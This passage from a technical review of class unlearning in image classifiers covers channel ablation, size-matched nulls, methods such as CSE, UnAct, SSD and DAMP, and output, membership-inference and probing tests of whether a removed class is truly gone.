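| Right channel | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each single ablation loses 40 photographs, or 80 in total, while the joint ablation loses 100. The other 20 show dogs facing the camera, which the classifier can recognize with either channel alone. If every dog faced the camera, neither single ablation would lose any photographs and both channels would look useless, although switching off both would remove the breed completely. A greedy search would have no basis for selecting either channel. Ranking by activation would find both, since both respond strongly.

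InceptionV1 also has channels that respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so switching it off to remove a breed of cat could make the network worse at recognising cars. *Zoom In* reports a similar case with dogs, in which one layer has a clean car detector but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Checking only neighbour classes for collateral damage could miss the drop in car recognition.

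### Self-repair and size-matched nulls

Redundant channels carry the same information before any edit, whereas in self-repair, later parts of the network change their output after an earlier part is removed and make up some of the loss. The dog-head channels suggest one way this could happen. The left-facing and right-facing chains inhibit each other, so removing the left-facing one would also remove its inhibition of the right-facing one, which might then respond more strongly.

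Researchers first described self-repair in language models. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, looked for similar compensation in an image classifier. MambaVision's later stages contain attention blocks, which work as in a vision transformer, and Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in sequence. Each block adds its output to a running total that all later blocks take as input. The study switched off whole blocks and measured overall accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so it does not measure the effect of removing single channels or classes. But it addresses whether any disturbance of the same size would have done the same damage, which also matters when removing channels or classes.

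Kousar and Zia compared each ablation with a size-matched null. Mean ablation replaces a block's output with its average, which changes each channel by some amount. The null applies the same changes to different channels. If the real ablation changes three channels by +2, −1 and 0, the null might change them by 0, +2 and −1. The disturbance has the same size and occurs at the same point in the network, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

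In the smallest MambaVision model, which has 12 such blocks, switching off one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. The largest drop, 1.13 points, came from an attention block that would have ranked as the most important in an ordinary ablation study. The shuffled disturbances at the same place lowered accuracy even more, by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the effects of the real ablations and the shuffled disturbances differed by less than 0.05 points. The damage from switching off a single block therefore mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at that position and revealed little about the block's own contribution.

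The same test did find block-specific damage elsewhere. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real ablation and its null differed by up to 8.75 points for a single layer. Sometimes the null was more harmful, as in DeiT-Small's first layer, where it did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4. Estimates from a single shuffle could also be misleading. For one block of Swin-T, another transformer, the estimated difference was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 with ten. The differences in MambaVision were small partly because the damage itself was small. Relative to each model's damage, the block-specific part was about as large in the smallest MambaVision as in Swin-T, though much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

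Switching off all six attention blocks together reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. For the six Mamba blocks, the joint loss was 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Kousar and Zia built two nulls for the groups. The first shuffled each block's disturbance differently, which produced a loss of 4.2 points for the attention blocks. But real ablations of neighbouring blocks often push the running total in similar directions, so their effects add up, and separate shuffles destroy this alignment. The second null preserved the alignment by applying the same shuffle to all blocks in a stage. This increased the loss to 7.8 points, still far below 20.6.

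Alignment mattered more for pairs. Of the 66 possible pairs, nine did significantly more damage when ablated together than separately, and all nine consisted of two blocks of the same kind. When the researchers tested the four strongest pairs against aligned nulls, only one still stood out. Without that control, the ordinary accumulation of disturbances would have looked like evidence of redundancy in all four. The group result is better evidence that the blocks can substitute for one another, but it does not show whether the remaining blocks change their behaviour after an ablation, as in self-repair, or already carried the same information.

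### Contrastive Subnet Erasure

A method for removing classes has to find a group of channels that act together without including too many that other classes need. In *Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues look for such a group by contrasting the forget class with a few similar classes. To remove aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, they use all 5,000 training photographs of aeroplanes and 10% of those of birds and ships. The idea is that birds share the sky and the wings with aeroplanes, so the contrast should pick out what only aeroplanes have. The method, Contrastive Subnet Erasure (CSE), works layer by layer:

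1. Rescale every channel so that it has mean zero and variance one over all the chosen photographs.
2. Find directions along which the aeroplane photographs spread widely and the comparison photographs do not. For a direction v, the contrast is ρ = (vᵀ Σₜ v) / (vᵀ Σ_b v), where Σₜ and Σ_b describe the spread of the aeroplanes and of the comparison photographs. The method adds a small constant to Σ_b to keep the ratio stable. It keeps at most 50 directions.
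3. Give each channel a score s, which adds up the contrast of these directions, each weighted by the square of the channel's coordinate in it.
4. Select the smallest set of channels that holds 85% of the total score.
5. Move each channel towards its mean μ by the formula h′ = (1 − β)h + βμ, where β = (s − 0.1)/(s + 0.5), or zero if that is negative. A channel with a score of 0.7 moves halfway to its mean.
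6. Build the change into the weights of the next layer, so that the edited network runs as fast as the original.

Since β never reaches 1, the method weakens channels but does not completely remove any. It approximates a projection that would delete the high-contrast directions themselves. The approximation is good only if each direction lies mostly along a few channels.

The contrast formula can also give a low score to a channel that separates a class perfectly. Suppose a channel is 1 on all 5,000 aeroplane photographs and 0 on 1,000 comparison photographs. Its mean is 5/6, so the aeroplane values are 1/6 from the mean and the comparison values are 5/6 from it. The contrast is (1/6)² / (5/6)², or 1/25, which would put the channel near the bottom of the ranking. In real networks, channels that respond strongly to a class usually also vary a lot across images of that class, which may be why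 the method works anyway.

Pramanik and colleagues varied the comparison photographs to see how much they matter. Before the edit, a ResNet-18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) had a forget accuracy of 95% and a retain accuracy of 94%.

| Comparison photographs | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and ships, 15% of each class | 2% | 94% |
| Birds and ships, 10% of each class | 2% | 93% |
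| Birds and ships, 5% of each class | 2% | 85% |
| Trucks and cats | 2% | 81% |
| None | 2% | 76% |

Forget accuracy was the same in every row, so only retain accuracy distinguished a careful edit from a crude one. However, retain accuracy includes the classes used to fit the edit, although the test photographs are new. The 17-point gap between the second row and the last is an average over nine retained classes, or 153 points in total. Birds and ships alone could account for all of it if each had lost about 77 points without the protection. Protecting trucks and cats instead raised retain accuracy by only 5 points, so similarity to the forget class does seem to matter. But separate results for the other seven classes would be needed to know how far the benefit extends beyond the two used to fit the edit.

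A second experiment replaced the selected channels with random ones, again editing 18% of the channels in each block. This still reduced forget accuracy from 95% to 15%, with a retain accuracy of 84%, so a large drop in forget accuracy is not enough to show that the ranking works. The evidence for the ranking is that the selected channels did better on both measures, with a forget accuracy of 2% and a retain accuracy of 93%.

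Surprisingly, damping random channels hurt the classification of aeroplanes much more than that of the other classes, possibly because the damping strength β still depended on each channel's aeroplane score. Even in a random set, the channels that affected aeroplanes most would then have been damped most. In that case the control was not fully random. A stricter null edit would also shuffle the damping strengths among the channels, much as Kousar and Zia shuffled their disturbances.

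*Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning* also tests whether an edit fitted on one dataset works on another. It removes aeroplanes using CIFAR-10 and tests on ImageNet's airliners, and it removes trucks and sharks using ImageNet and tests on CIFAR. It reports that CSE removes more of the target class and preserves more of the other classes than earlier methods. This is a harder test than using new photographs from the same dataset, but the two datasets are not fully independent. All the networks were first trained on ImageNet, and the comparison photographs come from the evaluation dataset, so the edit has already been adapted to some of the retained classes in that dataset.

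Some of the supporting figures also need caution. The supplement describes SCRUB, a competing method, as deleting up to 32 directions per layer without training, but SCRUB trains the network to imitate the original on retained photographs. In another test, the researchers removed eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes and reported a retain accuracy of 89% for the retrained model, lower than with six classes removed. A classifier with only two classes to choose between should normally do better. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) found in *UnAct* that a retrained model's accuracy rose to 97.9% after five classes were removed.

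### How many channels one class occupies

UnAct is a simpler method that needs only photographs of the forget class. In ResNet-18 it edits the last block, whose 512 channels become the features. It ranks these channels by their average activation on the forget class and damps the top ones, both in the filters that produce them and in the head's weights applied to them. It then re-ranks the channels in the edited network and repeats.

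Repeating the edit gives a rough measure of how widely a class is spread across channels. In one setting on CIFAR-10, UnAct damped about six channels per round to 1% of their strength. Muizz and colleagues measured the distance to a retrained model as the sum of the gaps in forget accuracy and retain accuracy. This distance was 93.7 points before the edit, 90.0 after one round, 52.7 after ten and 0.08 after 20. By then the method had edited up to 120 channels, nearly a quarter of the layer. Damping the top 128 in a single round gave almost the same result, 0.15. A shortcut connection also explains part of the early resistance, because it carries some of each channel's signal past the edited filter. Even so, stopping after the six most active channels would have suggested that they hardly matter.

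If one of ten classes needs about a quarter of the channels, a hundred classes cannot all have separate channels. To measure the sharing directly, Muizz and colleagues took the quarter of the channels most active on the forget class and calculated what fraction of the layer's total activation came from these channels, separately for the forget class and the retained classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Share for the forget class | Share for the retained classes | Ratio |
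|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 83.7% | 19.1% | 4.38 |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 74.6% | 23.4% | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 64.0% | 25.2% | 2.54 |

CIFAR-20 sorts the photographs in CIFAR-100 into 20 broader classes, so the last two rows use the same pictures with different labels. As the number of classes grows, the selected channels become less specific to any one class, and the collateral damage increases. With each dataset's best setting, UnAct's retain accuracy was 0.01 points below the retrained model's on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 points below it on CIFAR-100. When the researchers removed five CIFAR-100 classes one after another, retain accuracy fell from 76.4% after the first to 70.8% after the fifth. The trend suggests that a single breed among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be even harder to remove without collateral damage, although these experiments did not include one.

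UnAct reduced forget accuracy to zero on all three datasets, but most of the other evidence points to output suppression. Muizz and colleagues compared it with simply blocking the class in the classification head, which came within 0.09 to 0.33 points of the retrained model, about as close as any of the unlearning methods. A linear probe on UnAct's features still separated the forget class with an AUROC of at least 0.98, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the retrained models. In a relearning test, ten training steps, each with five photographs of the forget class, brought UnAct's forget accuracy back to 37% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0% and 1% for the retrained models.

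UnAct also changed which labels the forgotten photographs received. On CIFAR-10, it gave only 31% of them the same label as the retrained model did, compared with 62% for the trivial edit. Two methods with the same forget accuracy and retain accuracy can therefore make very different mistakes.

UnAct has the advantage of fixing in advance how many channels it edits. Selective Synaptic Dampening has no such limit because it damps every weight whose importance to the forget class exceeds a threshold. When there were too few photographs to estimate importance reliably, it sometimes wrecked the whole network, lowering retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as 85 points. Forget accuracy also goes to zero in a wrecked network, which is another reason not to report it alone.

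The ranking also has to suit the network's design. In a vision transformer, ranking units by activation left the forget class almost intact. UnAct worked there only after Muizz and colleagues ranked units by their estimated contribution to the class score instead, and even then retain accuracy was 6.5 points below the retrained model's.

### Pruning combined with training

One remedy for the collateral damage caused by shared channels is to train the network so that its channels overlap less. During the original training, Gong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the filters of each layer to be orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two filters' weights is zero. The penalty is the size of WWᵀ − I, where each row of the table W holds one filter's weights and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

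They then damped the 5% of filters in each layer with the largest activation differences. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the penalty, forget accuracy fell to zero and retain accuracy was 90.3%. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the same procedure left forget accuracy at 43.3% and retain accuracy at 89.6%. Since retain accuracy was about the same in both networks, the penalty seems to have made the class easier to isolate rather than just making the network more fragile. However, the penalty has to be applied during training, so it does not help with a classifier already trained without it.

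Stronger damping greatly increased collateral damage without visibly affecting forgetting. When Gong and colleagues raised the minimum damping from 40% to 100%, retain accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.5%, while forget accuracy stayed at zero. Forget accuracy alone would have given them no reason to stop at 40%.

PruneForget removes a class while pruning the network for speed. First it trains the network to make more errors on the forget class while shrinking the weights with the highest gradient scores. Then it deletes a fixed share of the channels (half in the CIFAR-10 experiments), giving priority to those with high scores. Finally, it trains the smaller network again. The reference is a retrained model pruned in the ordinary way.

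On CIFAR-10, PruneForget misclassified every photograph of the removed class, but so did ordinary pruning with no unlearning step. Pruning normally includes further training. The running time fell by almost half when the researchers removed half the classes, which suggests that this training used only the retained photographs. Training on those alone may have been enough to stop the network from predicting the removed class. The average gap to the reference was 0.14 points for PruneForget and 0.15 for ordinary pruning, but ordinary pruning was slightly closer to the reference in output probabilities. These results give no good reason to think that the choice of channels caused the forgetting.

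The gradient score does seem to help with a different task, removing the influence of a random half of the training photographs. In Tai and colleagues' experiment, replacing the score with random numbers raised the average gap from 0.06 to 1.09 points. This result may not carry over to removing a class.

Pruning can also target a misleading cue that appears across classes. In *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, Danek and Ramaswamy tried to remove a watermark cue from networks that distinguish just two ImageNet classes. They divided the 512 channel dimensions of one layer into four groups of directions and found that one group responded to watermarks. They blocked this group, measured how much each filter in the network still contributed to the answer, and pruned the filters that contributed least. They briefly retrained the network between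 rounds of pruning.

When the task was to tell cartons from dugongs (a kind of sea mammal), the method improved accuracy on dugong photographs with watermarks, which a network that relied on watermarks would mistake for cartons. Overall accuracy was also higher than with ordinary pruning. But the blocked group made up a quarter of the layer's dimensions, and the comparison didn't include blocking a different group of the same size. That test would have shown whether the benefit came from removing watermarks in particular.

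On the harder task of telling crates from packets, the original network classified only about 60% of watermarked packet photographs correctly, and concept-aware pruning did not significantly improve this. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that a network with few other clues may relearn the watermark during retraining, through directions that the edit didn't block. Their procedure also lifts the block during the retraining between rounds, so the network can go back to using the original directions. Without this retraining, the network's performance collapsed.

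## Output tests: comparing edited models with a retrained one

Most studies of class removal judge an edited network by its outputs, comparing its forget accuracy and retain accuracy with those of a retrained model. This comparison doesn't need access to the network's layers, so it works for any kind of edit, including the many methods that remove a class by training the network further.

### How the main methods work

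Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to raise the loss on photographs of the forget class. The loss has no upper limit, so this can wreck the network, and many versions add ordinary training on retained photographs to prevent that.

Random relabelling gives each photograph of the forget class the label of a randomly chosen retained class and trains the network on these false labels. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retained photographs alone, with the aim of making the network forget the omitted class. One version first replaces the classifier head with a randomly initialised one. Distillation uses the original network as a teacher and trains a copy to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on retained photographs, but to give every class the same probability on photographs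 of the forget class.

Other methods limit which weights can change. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how strongly the loss on the forget class depends on each weight. By default, it updates only the half of the weights that this loss depends on most, using random relabelling and ordinary training on retained photographs.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure a weight's importance by its average squared gradient. Let I_f be the importance of a weight θ on the forget class and I its importance on the whole training set. If I_f is greater than αI, the weight becomes

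θ′ = θ · min(λI / I_f, 1)

and otherwise it stays the same. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget class as to the training set shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Removing the rocket class from a CIFAR-100 classifier changed only 1.7% of the weights.

Logit masking is the simplest method. A logit is a class's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Masking sets the forget class's logit to minus infinity every time the network runs and leaves all the weights unchanged. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, used an equivalent edit as a naive baseline, removing the class's output from the head.

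### Masking passes the accuracy test

Hatami and colleagues compared networks edited with their own method, DAMP, with the original network, a retrained one and networks edited with the seven methods above. They tested a five-layer convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The methods that involve training ran for ten epochs. The table shows retain accuracy after removing one CIFAR-100 class.

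| Model | Five-layer network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.53% | 59.65% | 48.11% |
| Retrained | 67.86% | 59.05% | 50.18% |
| Logit masking | 67.71% | 59.76% | 48.16% |
| DAMP | 67.35% | 59.34% | 48.02% |
| Random relabelling | 67.08% | 58.48% | 52.11% |
| Fine-tuning with a new head | 64.65% | 55.78% | 49.88% |
| Distillation | 65.29% | 55.08% | 48.94% |
| SSD | 66.18% | 31.90% | 45.91% |
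| SalUn | 67.80% | 30.12% | 51.95% |
| Gradient ascent | 59.17% | 3.70% | 48.97% |

Forget accuracy was zero for the retrained model and for every edit except distillation, which left it at 15% in the five-layer network and 11% in ResNet-18. Masking is one of the best methods in the table by these measures, and in ResNet-18 its retain accuracy was slightly higher than the retrained model's. Since masking changes no features, a good result on this test cannot show whether an edit removed the concept from the model's representations or only suppressed it in the output.

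Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, got the same result with an almost identical trick. They subtracted 25 from the forget class's bias in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. This took 0.02 seconds, compared with about 35 minutes for retraining. Forget accuracy fell to zero. Retain accuracy was 76.56%, close to the retrained model's 77.18% and higher than with any of the seven published methods in the comparison.

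Masking also performed about as well as retraining in a harder output test. Hatami and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of test photographs, designed to cause errors. Under two such attacks, retain accuracy was 82.0% and 65.2% for the masked network, and 80.2% and 66.2% for the retrained one. Forget accuracy stayed at zero for both networks.

Masking is a good reference for collateral damage, although it is useless as evidence of removal. A masked network cannot output the forget class, so any retained photograph previously misclassified as that class now gets its next-best label, which is sometimes correct. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, masking one class raised retain accuracy from 84.80% to 86.82%. An edited network that scored 84.80% would therefore look undamaged compared with the original, but it would score two points lower than the original restricted to the same nine labels.

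### Why the rankings are unstable

In the table, SSD and SalUn appear to do severe damage to a ResNet-18, but other researchers measured much less. When Zheng and colleagues removed one CIFAR-100 class from their own ResNet-18, retain accuracy was 74.28% with SSD and 75.33% with SalUn, at most three points below the retrained model. Foster and colleagues reported 74.54% for SSD when they removed the rocket class, above their retrained model's 72.83%.

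The other two studies started from a ResNet-18 with about 76% accuracy, whereas the ResNet-18 that Hatami and colleagues used had only 59.65%, less than their five-layer network. They also used a stricter threshold for SSD (α = 25 instead of 10), which should have protected more weights. The low score may therefore reflect their network or implementation more than the method. But SSD can fail elsewhere too, as Zheng and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where it lowered retain accuracy from 95.53% to 85.24% and still left forget accuracy at 38.76%.

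Extra training can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. The vision transformer in the DAMP study had a retain accuracy of 73.89% on CIFAR-10 before any edit. This rose to 82.61% with random relabelling and 80.29% with gradient ascent, while the retrained model reached 76.88%. The original transformer was probably undertrained, and ten more epochs that included retained photographs raised its retain accuracy more than the removal lowered it. A fair control would train the original for the same ten epochs on all classes and then mask the forget class.

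Hatami and colleagues used one random seed and describe their single-class results as averages over five runs, each removing a different class. But the table may show only one class, because all the single-class forget accuracies for CIFAR-100 are whole numbers. Accuracy on one class with 100 test photographs is always a whole percentage, while an average over five classes usually would not be.

A forget accuracy of zero may also not last through further edits. In another experiment, Hatami and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another. After random relabelling had removed aeroplanes and then cars, accuracy was zero on cars but averaged 44.5% over the two classes, so the network must have been recognising about 89% of aeroplanes again. This may have happened because the photographs retained in the second round included correctly labelled aeroplanes. The study's summary score did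 not reflect the recovery because it counted only the most recently removed class.

### How DAMP edits a network

DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection) changes the weights with a formula instead of further training. It edits the network at five stages, from the early layers to the last.

At each stage, DAMP averages the activations that enter the next layer, separately for each class. These averages are the class prototypes. It then subtracts from the forget class's prototype everything that a weighted sum of the retained prototypes can reproduce. What remains is the residual direction, which should represent what is peculiar to the forget class. If q is this direction scaled to length one and W holds the next layer's weights, the new weights are

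W′ = W(I − α q qᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The next layer then responds to q with only 1 − α times its former strength. The value of α depends on the stage:

α = (2a − 1) · ℓ/5

Here ℓ is the stage number, from 1 to 5, and a is the accuracy with which a linear probe separates the forget class from the retained classes at that stage. If a is below 0.5, α is zero. For example, a probe accuracy of 0.9 at the third stage gives α = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The edits are weaker in early layers because those layers detect edges and textures that all classes share.

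DAMP's strongest edit is to the classifier head, the layer after the fifth stage, so it changes only how the head uses the features. Only the weaker edits at the first four stages can change the features themselves. Part of the drop in forget accuracy may therefore be output suppression.

In some runs, Hatami and colleagues also increased α by hand. For the vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, they added 3.0 to every value. If α is 3.5, for example, the factor 1 − α is −2.5, so the next layer responds to the forget direction 2.5 times as strongly as before, with the opposite sign. This could lower the forget class's score sharply, but it does not remove the information.

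DAMP did worst when the researchers removed several Tiny ImageNet classes from the five-layer network. Its retain accuracy was 34.68%, compared with 54.69% for the retrained model. On the same task in ResNet-18, DAMP's retain accuracy was 52.12%, about one point below the retrained model's 53.15%.

The number of features probably explains the difference. The five-layer network has 128 features, and Tiny ImageNet has well over 128 retained classes. A weighted sum of 128 prototypes can reproduce any point in a 128-dimensional space, unless some prototypes are redundant. Only rounding error would then remain of the forget class's prototype at the last stage, and the method would have to rely on earlier layers, which matter more for the retained classes. ResNet-18 has 512 features, enough to leave a residual. On the full ImageNet, with 999 retained classes, 512 features would also be too few,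 but ResNet-50's 2,048 would be enough.

### The selectivity score

To look beyond outputs, Hatami and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer and combined two measurements:

selectivity = (fall in forget AUC) − (fall in retain accuracy)

Forget AUC is the AUROC of a probe that separates the forget class from the retained classes. Retain accuracy here is the accuracy of a probe trained to distinguish the retained classes from one another. Selectivity is the drop in forget AUC minus the drop in retain accuracy, both relative to the original network. If an edit lowers forget AUC by 8 points and retain accuracy by 3, its selectivity is 5 points.

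Masking scores exactly zero on this measure because it does not change the activations, so the measure detects what the accuracy test misses. When the researchers removed cats and dogs from the five-layer network on CIFAR-10, the existing methods had low or negative selectivity, while DAMP came much closer to the retrained model. This is the study's best evidence that DAMP does more than suppress outputs.

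However, very different results can produce the same score. An edit that lowers both quantities by 30 points also scores zero, even though it has changed the network substantially. Reporting the two falls separately would avoid this problem. A higher score is not always better, either. If the goal is to match a retrained model, the edit should have the same selectivity as that model. An edit with higher selectivity has removed more than leaving the class out of training would have.

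### What a bias shift reveals

Hatami and colleagues found strongly negative biases after applying many existing methods, another possible sign of output suppression. DAMP left the bias unchanged.

A lower bias is not proof of a superficial edit, though, because retraining produces one too. Zheng and colleagues derived the reason from the usual training loss. For each training photograph, the slope of the loss with respect to the bias of class k is

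p_k − 1 if the photograph belongs to class k, and p_k if it does not

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Training moves the bias against the slope, so a class's own photographs raise its bias and all others lower it. If the class has no photographs in the training set, its bias only ever goes down.

The shift in bias was also small. The stability scores that Zheng and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 networks imply that the forget class's bias differed from the average retained bias by 0.03 in the original model, 0.16 in the retrained model and 0.64 in the SCRUB model. When Hatami and colleagues lowered the bias for frogs by 5.5 in their five-layer network, it still recognised 19% of frogs. The networks are different, but a gap of less than 1 is unlikely to explain by itself why forget accuracy fell to zero.

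A normal bias also doesn't show that the class is gone. Zheng and colleagues developed two training procedures that keep the forget class's bias close to those of the other classes. Both train only the head and leave the features unchanged. On CIFAR-100, one of them reached zero forget accuracy and 76.67% retain accuracy, with a smaller bias gap than the retrained model's.

DAMP's unchanged bias is also weak evidence, both for the same reason and because DAMP's formula doesn't change the biases. In a useful extra test, Hatami and colleagues gave the DAMP network the same bias changes as the retrained model. Retain accuracy stayed at 92.4% and forget accuracy at zero, so DAMP's effect does not depend on the bias, though it could still depend on the head's other weights. Anyone who can read the weights can reliably tell from an extreme bias which class someone tried to remove.

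### Where the forgotten photographs go

Accuracy measures only whether the network avoids the forget class's label. A stricter output test also checks what the network predicts instead. Foster and colleagues give the example of a network that calls a Boeing aircraft a mushroom, although it can classify other aircraft. A network that had never trained on Boeings would be unlikely to make this error, so the error suggests that someone has edited the network.

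Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) based a test on this idea in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*. They found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without cars classified most cars as trucks. To test an edited network, they trained a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other retained classes using only the network's truck score, then counted how many car photographs it labelled as trucks.

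The share was 90% for retrained networks and 77% after fine-tuning, but 35% after random relabelling, 17% after gradient ascent and 7% after SalUn. Random relabelling does badly because it trains the network to scatter cars over all the other classes, whereas a retrained model assigns most of them to the most similar class. The equivalent test for a Tibetan terrier would check whether the edited network confuses it with a Lhasa apso about as often as a retrained model does.

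The same researchers propose a better target for training. They set the forget class's probability to zero, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and then shift them towards classes similar to the forget class. Suppose the original network gives a photograph of a car probabilities of 0.90 for "car", 0.06 for "truck" and 0.04 for "cat". Rescaling gives 0.60 for "truck" and 0.40 for "cat", the same result as masking. If the similarity adjustment triples the weight of "truck", the target becomes about 0.82 for "truck" and 0.18 for "cat". Training towards these targets raised the share of cars classified as trucks to 84%.

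Baumhauer and colleagues tested whether a network's full set of scores could reveal that it had been masked. They trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and then removed the aeroplane output from each. They trained another 100 without aeroplanes. They then trained detectors to distinguish the two kinds using the scores from 70 networks of each, and tested them on the other 30 of each. On photographs of aeroplanes, one detector was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could recognise the masked networks because their original training had pushed the other nine scores unusually low on aeroplanes.

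Baumhauer and colleagues almost hid this trace with a small change to the head, which then adds the same number to all nine remaining scores of a photograph. For the average aeroplane photograph, this number is large enough to bring the scores up to a normal level, and for the average photograph of any other class it is zero. The same type of detector was then right only about 57% of the time. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the predicted label nor the probabilities, so a user who sees only those would get exactly the same output as with masking. Even a detailed comparison of scores can therefore miss an edit that leaves all the features intact.

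### Membership inference

Many studies add a membership inference attack to their output tests, which exploits networks' tendency to be more confident about images they trained on than about new ones. In a common version, the attacker trains similar networks on known data, records their outputs for images inside and outside the training set, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups of outputs.

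Foster and colleagues used such an attack to check SSD. Before SSD removed the rocket class from ResNet-18, the attack labelled 93.4% of the rocket photographs as training images. Afterwards it labelled only 2.2% that way, close to the retrained model's 1.0%. This does not by itself confirm that the class is gone, because another experiment in the same study shows that membership and recognition are separate.

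In that experiment, the researchers removed 100 random CIFAR-10 photographs instead of a class. A network retrained without them still classified 94.1% of them correctly, as the earlier example of the dog owner's ten photographs would suggest. The attack labelled 74.2% of them as training images for the retrained network, compared with 75.8% for the original. The attack apparently relied on confident predictions, which the retrained network could make without having seen those photographs.

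Triantafillou and colleagues noted that the reverse can also happen. If a network is equally confident about training and test photographs of Tibetan terriers, the attack fails, even though the network may recognise them all.

The lowest possible attack score is also the wrong goal. One of CIFAR-20's broad classes includes photographs of the sea. A ResNet-18 retrained without those photographs still put 91.5% of sea pictures in the right broad class, and the attack labelled 52.1% of them as training images. Random relabelling cut these figures to 46.8% and 4.5%. The edited network had become much worse at recognising the sea than a network that had never trained on those photographs, so its lower attack score should not be taken as better privacy. The experiment is also useful as a test of removal because the sea has no class score of its own, so masking could not have removed it without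 removing the whole broad class.

*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) describes an attack that tries to infer whether a network has unlearned a whole class, and distinguishes it from the usual attack on single images. The truck test above is also an attack on a class, since it looks for signs that the network once trained on cars. Such attacks suit class removal better than single-image attacks do, but they still concern the network's history. A retrained model should pass them even if its features make the class easy to pick out.

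### The limits of any output test

Output tests can show that an edit has failed, as when distillation left 11% of the forget class recognisable, and can reveal damage to retained classes. They may be enough for a service that returns only class names, at least for photographs like those in the test set.

No output test can prove that the class has gone from the weights. Baumhauer and colleagues argue that someone could train a new network without the forget class, use it to answer every query, and keep the old network in the same file. The outputs would be those of a genuine retrained model, so no output test could detect the old network, but anyone with the file could still run it.

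## Probing and relearning tests: what the features still hold

A network can give exactly the same scores as a retrained model and still keep the forget class separate in its features. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves this with a short construction. ResNet-18 describes each photograph with 512 features, but a head for ten classes computes only ten weighted sums of them, so the features can shift in many directions without changing the scores. If every aeroplane's features in a retrained model were shifted by a large fixed amount along one of these directions, the scores would stay the same, but a new linear classifier could easily find the aeroplanes. To detect such differences, researchers either freeze the features and measure how well they separate the forget class, or try to teach the network the class again.

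### Measuring frozen features

The most common measurement is the accuracy of a linear probe, here a new head trained on the frozen features. Gao and colleagues train it on photographs of every class, including the forget class. Logit masking would leave the probe's score unchanged.

The nearest-class-centre test needs no training. It averages the features of each class's photographs to get a centre μₖ, and assigns a new photograph x to the class with the closest centre:

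predicted class = the k that minimises ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖

The nearest-centre test counts every feature equally, whereas a probe can give a large weight to one informative direction and ignore many noisy ones. A class that scores well under a probe and badly under the nearest-centre test is separable but does not form a compact cluster.

A different approach is to compare the features of two networks directly. Subtracting one set of features from the other would not work, because two training runs can store the same information in different coordinates. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between photographs instead. Let each row of X hold one photograph's features in the first network, after subtracting the average, and let Y hold the same for the second network. Then

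CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of photographs. The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional and close to 0 if they have little in common.

### Zero at the output, 92% under a probe

Gao and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18, and did the same with five CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives average forget accuracy. The SVD method, which Kodge and colleagues used on the Tibetan terrier, finds the main directions of the activations and suppresses those specific to the forget class. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to raise the loss on the forget class, then repairs the damage with retained photographs.

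| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | 47.06% | 85.20% | 70.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.67% | 89.71% | 89.63% | 73.80% | 73.20% |
| Random relabelling | 0.00% | 92.49% | 80.25% | 79.00% | 87.20% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% | 93.70% | 77.80% | 85.60% |
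| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 62.72% | 73.60% | 71.00% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% | 55.30% | 72.40% | 72.40% |
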